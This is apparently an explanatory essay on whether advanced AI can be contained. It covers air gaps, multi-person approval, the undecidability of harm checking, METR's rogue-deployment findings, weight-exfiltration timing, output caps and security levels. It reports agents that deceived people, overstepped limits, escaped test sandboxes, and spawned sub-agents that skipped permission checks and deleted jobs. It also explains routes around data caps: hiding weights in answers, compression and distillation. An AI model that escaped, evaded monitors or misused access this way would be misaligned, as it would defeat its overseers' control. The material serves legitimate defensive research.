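The most familiar way to contain an AI is an air gap, which means leaving its computer or network with no connection to anything outside. In 2025 three computer scientists proposed a version for powerful AI models called Guillotine. According to the Berkman Klein Center (2025) at Harvard University, whose director James Mickens is one of the three, it would combine an air gap with hardware controls and fail-safes, much like the containment structure of a nuclear power plant. Ordinary software barriers are weaker. Schneier (2026), in *Using a VM to Contain an AI Agent*, reports a security researcher's conclusion that an off-the-shelf virtual machine, a simulated computer running inside a real one, cannot contain a modern agent with strong hacking skills.

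An air-gapped AI can't search the web, send email or serve customers over the internet. Someone has to carry every update in and every result out. Companies are instead giving their AIs more access. Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products*, from May 2026, says that a year earlier the company would have refused to give its model Claude enough access to take down an internal service. Such access is now routine, and Anthropic says it has made its developers more productive. Its engineers believe they have made failures less likely, but they accept that more access increases the damage a failure could do.

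A second design lets the AI communicate but keeps the channel narrow. *Superintelligence Cannot be Contained* (Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues, 2021) mentions a proposal by the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy to allow only yes-or-no answers. Each answer carries at most one bit, so at one answer a second, an AI would need about two million years to send out a file as large as Sable's weights. How much harm an answer can do depends on the question, though, and a single false "yes" to "Is this virus safe to release?" could kill a great many people. Getting the design of a new drug through yes-or-no answers would also take an enormous number of questions, which would let the AI send out far more information.

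The third idea is to require several people to approve anything dangerous, such as connecting the AI to a network. Vermeer and Heitzenrater call people "side channels", routes around the technical protections, but note that persuading someone is never certain to work and may give the attacker away. They suggest combining approval by several people with secret sharing, which splits a key so that no one person holds it. In the simplest version, one guard gets a random number and the other gets the key minus that number. Either number alone is random and reveals nothing about the key, as with a one-time pad, so an AI that completely wins over one guard still doesn't have the key.

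Extra guards help more if their decisions are independent. If an AI had a 60 percent chance of persuading each guard, which is Yudkowsky's record, and their decisions were independent, it would persuade all three of three guards about 22 percent of the time and all ten of ten about 0.6 percent of the time. At 95 percent each, it would still persuade all ten about 60 percent of the time. The guards' decisions would probably not be independent, since an argument that works on one engineer may well work on a colleague with the same training and employer. Extra guards also slow everything down, and people who approve hundreds of harmless requests a day tend to stop reading them.

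### What no program can decide

A better guard might be a program that examines an AI before it runs and decides whether it would do harm. Alfonseca and colleagues prove that no such program can work for every case. Their proof rests on the halting problem, which is the problem of determining whether a given program will ever finish on a given input. Alan Turing showed in the 1930s that no procedure can do this correctly for all programs. If one could, someone could write a program that applies the procedure to itself, then runs forever if the answer is "it finishes" and finishes if the answer is "it runs forever", so either answer would be wrong.

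Alfonseca and colleagues show that a perfect harm checker would solve the halting problem:

1. Suppose a checker exists that takes any program and any input, always finishes, and correctly answers whether running the program would harm people.
2. Take any program T and input I, and suppose someone wants to know whether T finishes on I.
3. Write a new program that first runs T on I, sealed off from the world, and afterwards does something known to be harmful.
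4. The new program reaches its harmful step only if T finishes. So it harms people if T finishes on I, and otherwise it does not.
5. Give the new program to the checker. If the checker answers "harmful", T finishes. If it answers "harmless", T runs forever.
6. The checker has now solved the halting problem for an arbitrary program, which Turing proved impossible. So no such checker exists.

To apply this to superintelligence, Alfonseca and colleagues assume that a superintelligent machine could run any program, with the state of the whole world as input. Predicting the machine's behavior would then require predicting the behavior of every program.

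The proof is correct, but it doesn't rule out containing a particular AI. *Response to 'Superintelligence cannot be contained'* (2021), from the University of Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, traces the core of the argument to a theorem that Henry Gordon Rice proved in 1953. It points out that no procedure can prove or disprove every mathematical statement, yet Pythagoras' theorem has a proof. Similarly, a program that prints "I am not dangerous" and stops is perfectly predictable, and engineers have proved that an entire operating system does what its designers intended.

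One of Alfonseca and colleagues' own examples now supports this reply. To show how hard prediction is, they cited the busy beaver problem, which is to find how much a very simple machine can write before it stops. Among machines with five internal states, the record holder ran for 47,176,870 steps, but nobody had been able to determine whether about 40 others would ever stop. Although the general problem is undecidable, an online collaboration settled all the remaining five-state machines in 2024 and proved that the record could not be beaten.

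CSER also suggests that engineers could build an AI that doesn't run arbitrary programs. This is less convincing for today's agents, which are useful because they write and run new code. Nor could anyone now prove much about what trillions of trained weights will do. Alfonseca and colleagues similarly say that formal verification, the practice of proving programs correct, works only for restricted classes of programs and inputs. But containment doesn't require predicting what the AI will do, because the barrier around it can be small, ordinary hardware and software, which engineers can verify even if they can't verify the AI.

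The proof also defines containment more strictly than people usually do. It requires a control strategy that stops the machine whenever it would do harm and "allows it otherwise". Unplugging the computer prevents harm but fails this test, because it stops harmless programs too. The theorem therefore doesn't rule out a checker that labels each program "safe", "harmful" or "can't tell" and blocks any it doesn't label safe. Such a checker could block every harmful program, but the theorem guarantees that it would sometimes block a harmless one too. With an AI as complicated as a superintelligence, it might block nearly everything, which again forces a choice between safety and usefulness.

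Alfonseca and colleagues themselves draw a modest practical conclusion from their proof. People already run billions of programs without proof that they are safe, and a checker that gives approximate answers could have an error rate as small as anyone likes, but not zero. A bigger obstacle is probably that no one knows how to define harm to people in terms a computer can use. The proof assumes such a definition, and even a perfect checker would need one.

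### Safeguards that have already failed

A simpler objection from critics of RAND's proposal is that people have already beaten most of these safeguards. Stuxnet, malware that security researchers discovered in 2010, damaged centrifuges at an Iranian uranium enrichment plant whose control systems had no internet connection. Faraday cages and encryption are no use once someone inside agrees to help. One reader commenting on *Regulating AI Behavior with a Hypervisor* (Schneier, 2025), a post about Guillotine, asked how anyone could secure computers against an AI when "we can't even secure" them against human hackers.

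Critics also point out how much would need protecting. Vermeer and Heitzenrater's safeguards are largely meant to protect things such as weapons, water supplies, power plants and cars from an AI, wherever it runs. Strengthening all of them would take years, which people may not have if AI improves quickly. But unlike a box, the safeguards would also protect against an AI that another company or government had built carelessly or had never tried to contain.

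Vermeer and Heitzenrater reply that security has never required perfection. Each layer should use up the attacker's time, computing power or energy, and increase the chance that someone notices. Safe makers, for example, rate a safe by how many minutes it withstands a burglar's tools, because they expect guards to arrive. By that standard, one successful attack doesn't make air gaps worthless, because the attack would have been much easier without the gap.

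But an attacker who thinks fast is harder to delay. If Sable's overnight run equals 14,000 years of one person's thought, a puzzle that would take a person a century would delay it by about seven minutes. Waiting for a guard to come on shift, however, takes as long for an AI as for anyone else. A container meant to delay an AI would therefore need to make it wait for physical events and people, and rely as little as possible on hard puzzles.

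Even that time is useful only if somebody notices the attempt. After agents broke out of evaluations and reached real systems in the summer of 2026, Verma (2026) argued in *Containing AI Agents Is Not the Same as Controlling Them* that the ability to detect a loss of control had not kept pace with AI's capabilities. Most security also assumes that defenders can recover from a failure. A bank can improve its vault after a theft, but the options after an AI has spread around the world are drastic. One that Vermeer (2025) examines in *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI* is shutting down the entire internet. Defenders therefore have to detect the attempt while the AI is still inside the outermost layer, and they have to be willing to switch off a very profitable machine.

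## Two views on which escape is not the main danger

People who disagree about containment mostly assume that a dangerous AI would want to get out. Some AI safety researchers doubt this, because an AI's developer already gives it excellent hardware, wide permissions and a role in building its successors, so it might gain more by staying. Others think that large models need too many computing resources to spread unnoticed, and that people who use AI to attack computers are the more immediate problem.

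### An AI with no need to leave

Sable loses a lot of computing power by escaping, since its coordinator has one percent of the GPUs that Galvanic used for the overnight run. While still inside the company, it had also turned Galvanic's training to its advantage. An AI that could do this again with each new model might never need to steal its own weights.

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI models, defines a rogue deployment in its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) as "a set of agents running autonomously without human knowledge or permission". A rogue deployment inside the developer doesn't have to move the weights, because they are already on the company's machines, and it can hide among legitimate jobs. But the company can shut it down once someone finds it. A rogue deployment outside the developer, which is the only kind that counts as an escape, needs a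 stolen copy of the weights and its own GPUs, but the developer can't shut it down.

Moody (2026), in *AI Agents Are Not Going "Rogue"*, calls the word "rogue" an unhelpful anthropomorphism that obscures important issues. METR's definition avoids most of this problem because it depends on what people know and permit, not on what the agents want. Agents that someone left running by mistake and everyone then forgot would count as rogue.

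An AI could also do serious harm without any rogue deployment. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) examines how a misaligned model might contribute to a catastrophe. Zvi Mowshowitz's commentary, *Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), lists the report's eight routes. Two are self-exfiltration and a persistent rogue deployment inside the company. In four others, the model does poor safety research across the board, undermines particular safety projects, hides backdoors in code, or poisons the data that will train later models. The remaining two are undermining research at other AI developers and undermining decisions in major governments. Only self-exfiltration requires the model's weights to leave the company. In most of the other routes, the agent would deliberately do its assigned work badly.

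### How much access AI already has

All of this depends on how much of a developer's work AI does. In *When AI builds itself*, Anthropic reports that as of May 2026 its model Claude had written more than 80 percent of the code being added to its codebase, up from the low single digits before February 2025. The typical engineer added eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, although Anthropic says that counting lines almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity. Claude also checks each proposed change for bugs and security flaws. If the model that writes the code and the model that reviews it share a fault, the second may miss problems the first introduced.

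Engineers also give Claude access to important machines. When a routine upgrade began to crash tens of thousands of training jobs, an engineer gave Claude access to the computing cluster with very little explanation. In about two hours, Claude found the setting responsible and confirmed a fix, work that would normally have taken two or three days.

AI's part in research has grown too. In April 2026 Anthropic published an experiment in which AI agents worked on an open question in AI safety, roughly whether a weaker model can reliably supervise a stronger one. They were scored on how much they closed the gap between the weak supervisor's own performance and the strong model's performance after training on correct answers. Two human researchers closed about 23 percent of the gap in a week. The agents closed 97 percent in 800 hours of combined work, using about $18,000 of computing. People had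 chosen the question and designed the scoring, and the result did not carry over cleanly to full-scale models. But the agents designed every experiment themselves, in a field whose results people may rely on to keep AIs under control.

Anthropic's staff also heavily use an unreleased model that the company calls Model 2. According to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic details unreleased Model 2, new alignment concerns* (2026), they use it to write software, automate other engineering tasks and generate training data. The training data it generates directly influences later models. The same article reports that Anthropic raised its estimate of the risk posed by misaligned models from "very low" to "low" in August, after several security incidents involving its models.

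AI is probably speeding up Anthropic's research. For METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), a small team spent 11 weeks studying internal data and interviewing about 15 employees. The team estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks at about twice the previous pace, and tentatively attributed 80 percent of the current speed-up to AI assistance. Lorica reports in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026) that the estimated pace ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times the earlier one depending on how METR analyzes the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 when METR includes other companies' models. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative.

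In August, Anthropic judged that AI had not yet doubled the pace of progress, which is its early warning threshold for models improving themselves. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that the catastrophic risk from the models of mid-July was low, but considers it plausible that they had already crossed this threshold. Faster research leaves people less time to examine each model before they use it to build the next one, though it does not indicate that a model is misaligned.

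People outside the AI companies are letting personal agents use their email and payment accounts. Such an agent can cause its user a lot of trouble, but it has no access to the training of its successor. Anthropic's *Risk Report* says a catastrophe caused by misalignment is unlikely to come from customers' use of the company's models, compared with use inside the company.

### Whether keeping a model internal makes it safer

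Developers sometimes respond to a worrying model by not releasing it. Anthropic has kept Model 2 for internal use. Mowshowitz suggests that the model may be highly specialized for the company's own tasks, or that it may be too dangerous to release, either because it could do harm directly or because it would speed up other developers.

There is a good case for holding a model back. Criminals can't misuse a model they can't access, and a company can monitor its own employees' use more closely than use by millions of customers. Holding Sable back would also have closed its route, which runs through Galvanic's customers.

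The opposing view is that a model may be most dangerous when its own developer uses it. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that some of the most severe risks of losing control may arise during internal deployment, often long before release. A misaligned model might start a rogue deployment inside the company, or poison its successor. Apollo, which evaluates models for AI companies, adds that testing a finished model shortly before release would be too late to catch this. If a company keeps a model internal, outside researchers also can't help find its faults.

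One side is worried about misuse and the other about misalignment. Holding a model back from release protects against misuse, but it protects against misalignment only if the company also limits what the model can access. Commercial pressure works against such limits, because the main reason to run a powerful model internally is to speed up the company's work, and the model does that better with more access.

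*Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*, from the AI governance research organization GovAI, therefore recommends placing independent evaluators inside AI companies and giving them access similar to an employee's. The evaluators would examine how a company monitors its agents, what permissions the agents have and how well aligned its models are, and would publish detailed reports at least every three months.

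### What METR found at four companies

METR's Frontier Risk Report is the closest thing to a test of whether AI could run out of control inside its developer. Between February 16 and March 16, 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI each gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including the models' raw chains of thought (the text in which a model reasons before it answers). The companies also shared confidential information about their models' abilities, their internal use and monitoring of AI, and the pace of progress.

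METR organized the evidence into means, motive and opportunity, where means covers the harmful actions that agents could carry out. METR's *Progress Report March* (2026) describes agents that could complete software projects that take experts days or weeks, as long as progress was easy to check. They were much weaker at strategic judgment, stealth and anticipating an opponent's actions, all of which a rogue deployment would need to survive for long.

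Motive is the question of whether agents would attempt something harmful. On hard tasks, agents routinely deceived people or overstepped their limits to finish, or to look as if they had finished. But METR knew of no case outside artificial scenarios in which agents had taken egregious actions to gain long-term power. An agent trying to complete a task might start unauthorized helpers, but once the task is over it has little reason to keep them running or protect them from shutdown.

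Opportunity is whether an attempt could succeed despite the company's safeguards. Based on a wide range of evidence, METR judged that internal agents plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start small rogue deployments, but not the means to make them highly robust. It judged that the agents could not have hidden a large deployment from an active investigation, or kept one going if the company had made shutting it down a high priority.

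The finding supports the view that trouble can start inside the company, but it weakens the claim that an AI would have no reason to leave. If a rogue deployment can't survive a determined search of the company's computers, an AI that wanted to keep running would do better elsewhere. A small rogue deployment might then be the first stage of an escape, since it would begin on the same network as the weights.

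METR is frank about the weaknesses of the exercise:

- Any company could have withdrawn without the public finding out, at any time before it approved the release of its confidential information.
- Companies could remove or anonymize such information, and METR mentioned this only where it judged the missing material highly relevant to its conclusions about risk.
- METR depends on good relations with the companies. In some cases it left out an unflattering claim that was neither solidly defensible nor especially relevant.
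- It tried not to invite comparisons between the companies.

The companies had no right to approve the final report, and METR stands by its conclusions. But METR avoided comparing the companies, so a reader can't tell whether all four were similarly exposed or one was much more exposed than the rest.

METR expected rogue deployments to become substantially more robust within months. It tentatively planned to repeat the exercise in late 2026, but by early December it had published no second report covering several companies. Its work from August to October covered only Anthropic and dealt mainly with the speed of research.

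METR's access has since improved. The October *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) was based only on Anthropic's own document, and Anthropic could have vetoed its publication. That month, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that a METR team had started to receive employee-like access. METR's *Our current approach to assessing risks of loss of control* now proposes to study, among other things, whether a developer's internal agents could cause serious harm without being caught.

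Until someone does this, the best public estimate of how robust a rogue deployment could be is from March, and models have changed a lot since then. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) conclude in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the abilities most relevant to AI research are also getting harder to measure.

People who place the main danger inside the company accept most of the book's argument, including its premises on unintended goals and the pursuit of power, but disagree about where an AI would pursue power. They would be wrong if developers restricted their AIs so tightly that a stolen copy could achieve more outside, or if companies reliably found and stopped misbehavior before it did much damage. In either case, a dangerous AI would have to leave to accomplish anything.

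Mowshowitz doubts that companies would notice in time, because Anthropic discovered only in a retrospective review that models had gained unintended internet access during tests. He is also not convinced that Anthropic can reliably stop a future model from exfiltrating itself, so worrying about what happens inside the company is no reason to stop worrying about escape.

### Too heavy to spread

Skeptics of escape often compare AI with ordinary malware. In May 2026 the research group Palisade Research reported that AI agents, when told to, could copy themselves through a chain of deliberately vulnerable computers. Live Science's *AI self-replication hacks 'no longer purely theoretical,' study finds* collects reactions from outside experts. Jeff Watkins, chief AI officer at the consultancy NorthStar Intelligence, described it as an agent performing a series of fairly standard intrusion tasks.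 Antoine Casanova-Mazet, head of innovation at HIM Business School, called it "a worm with a planner attached". A worm is a program that spreads by copying itself from one machine to the next.

Worms are usually small, but a large AI model can take up hundreds of gigabytes, and moving that much data around a company's monitored network would probably create a lot of suspicious traffic. Watkins said that a model as powerful as Anthropic's Mythos could not currently replicate itself because it needs too many resources. He is more concerned about "threat actors using agentic AI to accelerate familiar attack chains", and he ranks self-replication below ransomware and stolen passwords as a problem for now.

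This is a strong objection to a leading model spreading across the internet like a virus. It is weaker against Sable, which takes its weights out only once and does much of its work through customers' instances. An AI that makes one large transfer gives defenders far fewer chances to notice it than a worm that makes thousands. A smaller model would be easier to move but less able to plan, though this will matter less as small models improve.

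Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton University, defend a broader form of this skepticism in their essay *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). By "normal" they mean that AI resembles electricity or the internet, which changed the world over decades because organizations, laws and habits change slowly. They distinguish intelligence from power, which they define as the ability to change one's surroundings. In their view, people decide how much power an AI system gets, and will generally want to see it work reliably on less important tasks before trusting it with more important ones.

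They therefore expect people to control advanced AI largely with methods engineers already use. These include audits, monitoring, circuit breakers that halt a system when it behaves abnormally, and the rule of least privilege, which gives a program only the access its task requires. They would rather strengthen the defenses of likely targets of misuse than try to keep attackers from getting capable models. They also predict that AI will not greatly outperform trained people at persuading others to act against their own interests. If they are right, an AI in a box would find it much harder to persuade people to release it than Yudkowsky expects.

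Narayanan and Kapoor's account fits hospitals and power companies better than it fits AI developers. Inside Anthropic, AI took over most of the coding in little more than a year, and the company also gave it wider access. Least privilege is a sound rule, but a company in a hurry has reasons to relax it. Their argument is therefore weakest for AI developers, where other researchers think the main danger lies.

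Ordinary defenses would still help against an escaped AI. It would look for many of the same weaknesses as a criminal, so fixing them makes a company safer from both. The two differ after a successful attack, because the police can arrest a criminal who uses AI, and the criminal needs the world to go on much as before to spend the money.

Both experts in Live Science concede points to the book. Casanova-Mazet thinks the steep rise in success rates over the previous year is new, and Watkins accepts that self-replication is no longer purely theoretical. Their doubts about scale would no longer hold if a leading model ran for months, without human help, on hardware whose owners had not noticed it. Narayanan and Kapoor would have to reconsider if AI could reliably persuade well-prepared people to act against their own interests, or if institutions commonly gave AI control of critical systems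 before it had a good track record. Criminals could still be the more immediate problem in either case. Yudkowsky and Soares could accept that today, because their argument concerns an AI far more capable than anything criminals now use.

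## Whether the weights could be taken out

Sable can't run outside Galvanic until its eight terabytes of weights are copied out. How long that takes depends on how fast data can leave the company, which defenders can control.

### How long the transfer takes

Eight terabytes is 64 trillion bits. At 10 gigabits a second, an unremarkable speed for a data center, the transfer takes

6.4 × 10¹³ bits / 10¹⁰ bits per second = 6,400 seconds,

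or about 1.8 hours. At 100 megabits a second, roughly a home connection, it takes 7.4 days. If the company lets out only one gigabyte an hour, it takes 8,000 hours, which is 333 days. The same sum for smaller files shows how much the protection depends on size.

| Outgoing data | Sable's weights (8 TB) | The same file compressed to a quarter (2 TB) | A much smaller model (200 GB) |
|---|---|---|---|
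| 10 gigabits a second | 1.8 hours | 27 minutes | 2.7 minutes |
| 100 megabits a second | 7.4 days | 1.9 days | 4.4 hours |
| 1 gigabyte an hour | 333 days | 83 days | 8.3 days |

Security staff who need a day to notice and stop a strange transfer would be far too late in the top row but would have at least a week in the bottom row.

### Limits on outgoing data

A cap on outgoing data works well for protecting weights because the file is huge and the answers users want are small. A thousand-word answer is about six kilobytes, so one gigabyte holds some 170,000 of them. A cap can therefore delay a thief for months while most users never notice it. Few other secrets take up so much data. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (2026) notes that the know-how for building AI is spread across code, documents and people's memories, and that someone can pass on parts of it in a brief conversation.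 A data cap would not stop that, though an AI that left with only the know-how would still have to train a new model.

*Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft* (2026) calls such caps one of the most straightforward and effective defenses, and credits the idea to a 2024 proposal by the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt. In May 2025 Anthropic announced "preliminary" controls of this kind. Its systems can block traffic when unusual volumes suggest a theft, and it expected the caps eventually to be low enough to make stealing weights unnoticed very difficult, even for an attacker who had already compromised much of its network. By August 2026 its computing clusters blocked all outgoing traffic by default, according to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026).

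Compression weakens a cap by shortening the wait in proportion, as the table shows. An attacker who controlled the machines producing a popular service's answers might also get around the cap by hiding pieces of the file in those answers. A billion answers a day at six kilobytes each would come to six terabytes, so 32 hours of ordinary traffic would be as large as Sable's weights.

*Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (2025) proposes a check for that. Because a model produces its answers by a known procedure, a second computer given the same random numbers can repeat the calculation and check whether the model would have given that answer. A follow-up, *Anytime-valid detection of LLM weight exfiltration* (2026), tested a version on four models. It caught the cruder leaks quickly, but after 250 responses it had still missed some that carried only a few hundredths of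 a bit per token. At three hundredths of a bit, a service producing a trillion tokens a day would need almost six years to leak Sable's weights. A password would leak almost at once and might be enough to open a faster route.

Another way around the cap is distillation, which copies a model's abilities without its weights by training a second model on its answers. Townsend (2026), in *US Agencies Warn China Is Systematically Extracting Frontier AI Capabilities*, reports that three American security agencies accuse Chinese companies of doing this to American models. Anthropic counts a distillation attempt as successful if it gathers roughly 10,000 transcripts and they make another model measurably better at high-risk tasks, according to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (ai.rud.is, 2026). If each transcript is 100 kilobytes, they total one gigabyte, which Sable's cap would let through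 in an hour. But the result is a different model with some of the original's skills, and an AI that wanted its goals to survive couldn't be sure that the new model would share them.

Companies also have to move weights for ordinary business reasons. Anthropic's *Risk Report* of February 2026 lists the cloud services of Amazon, Google and Microsoft, besides Anthropic's own, as places where customers could use Claude Opus 4.6, then its best model. A cap on network traffic has to make exceptions for sending weights to the data centers that serve those customers, and a thief might imitate or redirect these large, fast, legitimate transfers. The cap also does not stop a person from carrying the weights out on a storage drive, and drives that hold eight terabytes can fit in a pocket.

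### Five levels of security

RAND's *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), by Nevo, Karpur and colleagues, sets out a five-level scale for judging such defenses as a whole. Each level is defined by the attacker it should stop. The team identified 38 distinct ways to attack, according to a summary by Irregular, a security company whose chief executive co-wrote the report. They then estimated which kinds of attacker could carry out each one.

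| Security level | Attacker it should stop |
|---|---|
| 1 | Amateurs |
| 2 | Professional hackers looking for an easy opportunity |
| 3 | Cybercrime syndicates and company insiders |
| 4 | Leading state hacking agencies in their routine operations |
| 5 | The most capable of those agencies when the theft is a top priority |

A company at level 3 should therefore withstand a criminal gang but not a determined foreign government. Anthropic has a separate scale with a similar name, and it moved to the third level in May 2025 when it released Claude Opus 4. The move added more than 100 security controls, including a requirement that two people approve any access to the weights and a rule that staff computers can run only pre-approved software. According to the February report, these protections are meant to stop most attackers who do not work for a government, but not states with the most advanced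 methods or "sophisticated insiders".

Six months later the company repeated this in its August report and added that no frontier developer (a company building the most capable models) yet protects its weights against such attackers. ai.rud.is lists its reasons for expecting the problem to get harder:

- New computing capacity keeps coming into use at providers whose security is uneven.
- AI improves attackers' abilities faster than defenders can mature.
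- Blocking distillation and other cheap ways to get at a model's abilities makes stealing the weights more attractive.

Outsiders judge the companies' security more harshly. On December 4, 2026, the *Financial Times* reported that OpenAI and Anthropic were at or just below RAND's level 3, citing two people familiar with the matter. Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic 'Highly Vulnerable' to Nation-State Hackers, Security Reviews Warn*, relays the report and Anthropic's objection that RAND made its assessments without access to the company's internal systems. Anne Neuberger, a former US deputy national security adviser, told the newspaper that the companies could do much more and should be required to. An outside assessment could easily be wrong by a level, but the dispute is about whether the companies would stop organized criminals. Anthropic agrees with its critics, in its own report,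 that it is vulnerable to government hackers.

Work on the top security level, SL5, has begun. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (2026) is the first revision of a standard for data centers that could plausibly thwart a leading state's top-priority operation. In *Securing AI from exfiltration*, multipliercg describes a task force that is building prototypes so that AI companies can adopt SL5.

The levels sort attackers partly by skill and money, and AI is making those categories less distinct. In September 2026, three researchers from Hacktron, a small Indian security firm, used Anthropic's Claude to help them break into OpenAI, according to CBS News' *3 guys hacked OpenAI using a rival Anthropic model* (2026). They did it as part of a bug-hunting program, according to Rao's *AI cybersecurity risks explode as Claude used to break into ChatGPT* (2026), but criminals can buy the same kind of help.

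### Who does the stealing

RAND's scale covers human thieves, but AI companies have long worried that models could escape on their own too. An early version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* listed both a model that someone steals to make weapons and one that "autonomously escapes during internal use". The developer loses control of the copy in either case, but a human thief can still switch it off, and may guard it less carefully than the developer did.

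A model that works as an agent inside the company already has an account, knows the code and can work at any hour, while a spy starts outside and has to find a way in and locate the file containing the weights. But a spy can wait years for a good moment, bribe people and carry the file out on a drive, and a spy working for a government already has access to GPUs. The model can't carry anything, so it has to send the file over a network that people may be watching, and it needs a machine at the other end.

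Theft of access is more common than theft of weights, and much easier to undo. In April 2026, contractors at companies that label data for Anthropic exploited a flaw to get a key to its models. The key gave them about two weeks of access to the restricted Mythos Preview, among other models. Anthropic cut them off within 90 minutes of finding out, according to ai.rud.is. The contractors never had the weights, and Anthropic could not have cut them off if they had.

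A person and a model working together would solve most of each other's problems. The model can find the file, explain the safeguards and write a plausible reason for a transfer, while the person approves the request or takes the drive home. An employee might help because they believe a false explanation or think the model deserves to be free. Sable pays or deceives people throughout its story. Requiring two people to approve access helps, unless both accept the same argument.

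In its February report, Anthropic examined whether Claude Opus 4.6 could steal its own weights and then keep itself running. It judged that the theft would take considerable planning but only a few highly suspicious actions. It argued that a model attempting this would very likely have to reason about it openly, and would fail visibly much more often than it succeeded. It also suggested that catching a model in the act might reduce risk by more than a successful theft would increase it. Anthropic rated monitoring and the model's apparent lack of any wish to leave as "moderate" safeguards, and the extra security around the weights as a "weak" one.

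That ranking makes the case depend more on the model's character and on people reading its reasoning than on security controls. The ranking was reasonable for a model that often failed at complicated tasks, but it would not carry over to Sable, which seldom fails and reasons in vectors nobody can read. Mowshowitz also rejects the company's argument that such a theft would have limited consequences. He sees no reason to presume that it would not be "quite bad" if Model 2 got out.

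### What has happened so far

Nobody has publicly reported a frontier model moving its own weights out of its developer's systems. In the incidents of summer 2026, models acted on other organizations' systems, but their weights did not leave. *AISN #78* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) reports that on July 16 Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, announced that it had detected an autonomous attack on its systems, and that days later OpenAI revealed that its own models were responsible. Anthropic then found three cases in which Claude had gained unauthorized access to other organizations' computers during tests.

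The cases are weak evidence of how well Anthropic guards its weights because, according to Anthropic, its tests ran on separate machines with no access to its sensitive internal systems. The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* treats the whole series as a failure to control the places where companies deliberately test models without safeguards, rather than as a series of escapes. That fits Anthropic's cases, where someone had left internet access open by mistake, better than OpenAI's, where the models got out of a sealed sandbox through a previously unknown flaw. The software around the weights also has unknown flaws.

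Organizations that are broken into don't always notice either. Anthropic had reached two of the three that Claude entered, and neither had detected anything. The lack of any reported theft is therefore only moderate evidence that none has happened. It is better evidence that models haven't stolen weights than that foreign intelligence services haven't, because companies record at least some of what models do, while an intelligence service would try to keep a success secret for years.

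### When the model runs the defenses

Most security against spies assumes that the company can trust its own software and most of its staff. That assumption is weaker when a model writes most of the company's code, as Claude does at Anthropic, because the cap on outgoing data is a software setting. Someone has to write it, change it when the business needs more capacity, and check the alarms. If agents do this work, a misaligned model could raise the cap, or approve another instance's request to raise it, in a change that looked like maintenance.

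Anthropic does not claim that its weight protections stop sophisticated insiders, whom its February report defines as those with persistent access to systems that process model weights, or the ability to request access for a limited time. Anthropic had human employees in mind, but an AI agent working on those systems would also fit the definition, so separate measures have to cover it. By August, these included sandboxes or automatic checks for the most autonomous agents, and automated review of changes to infrastructure code. Anthropic also reduced the number of human and automated accounts with standing access to the weights, and temporarily moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy. It now names "our own models hacking out of Anthropic systems" as a risk it has to manage.

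These measures had a serious gap in at least one case. ai.rud.is describes how an employee gave an agent an open-ended task on a cluster with very sensitive resources, where nobody was logging or monitoring the work. Because of old instructions that no one had revisited, the agent started other agents that skipped the usual permission checks, and one of them deleted many other jobs. The company learned of the agents only because of the deletions. It believes the agent meant to delete only its own jobs, but has no record to confirm this. If the agent had copied a file instead, there would have been no deletions to alert the company.

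The best answer is probably to keep a few defenses out of any model's reach. Sending Sable's file over a cable that can carry only 100 megabits a second would take a week whatever the software did, and people could set and check a hardware limit without using the AI it is meant to contain. Such limits would hamper the company's normal work, because the clusters that hold the weights also exchange enormous amounts of data with other data centers. Every fast connection left open for that purpose needs its own safeguard.

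## Whether copies could find machines to run on

Once its weights are outside Galvanic, Sable needs hardware to run them, and in the book it gets hold of 2,000 GPUs. Most experiments on AI systems that copy themselves have used models that fit on one or two GPUs, so their results only partly apply to Sable.

### How many copies 2,000 GPUs can hold

A GPU works fast only on numbers in its own memory. The A100, a common data-center chip, has up to 80 gigabytes. Sable's eight terabytes would fill 100 A100s, so 2,000 of them would hold 20 copies. Some newer chips have 192 gigabytes, so one copy would need 42 of them and 2,000 would hold 47 copies. Smaller models need far less memory, such as the one in the last row of the table, a mid-sized open-weight model whose weights anyone can download and run.

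| Size of the model | 80 GB chips per copy | Copies on 2,000 | 192 GB chips per copy | Copies on 2,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 TB (Sable) | 100 | 20 | 42 | 47 |
| 2 TB (Sable compressed to a quarter) | 25 | 80 | 11 | 181 |
| 119 GB (an open-weight model) | 2 | 1,000 | 1 | 2,000 |

These figures don't account for the working memory a model needs to keep track of the text it is processing. If Sable set aside a quarter of each 80-gigabyte chip for that, each copy would need 134 chips, so 2,000 chips would hold only 14 copies.

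Each of Sable's 14 copies can do many jobs at once. To produce each token, the chips must read through the weights. An A100 can read its whole memory about 25 times a second, so a copy could write at most about 25 tokens a second on a single job, even if all its chips worked in perfect step. The chips spend most of that time fetching the weights rather than doing arithmetic with them, and once a chip has fetched some, it can apply them to a hundred jobs almost as quickly as to one. Engineers call this batching, and AI companies use it to serve many customers from one copy. With 100 jobs in each batch, Sable's 14 copies could pursue 1,400 lines of work. Working memory limits the size of a batch, since every job takes up some.

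### Renting or stealing the hardware

Two thousand GPUs are a tiny share of the world's supply, 0.1% if that supply is two million chips. *AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms* (Guan, Blanchard and colleagues, 2026) reports that millions of chips of the A100's class have shipped over the past four years, and that cloud providers, research groups and ordinary companies all run them.

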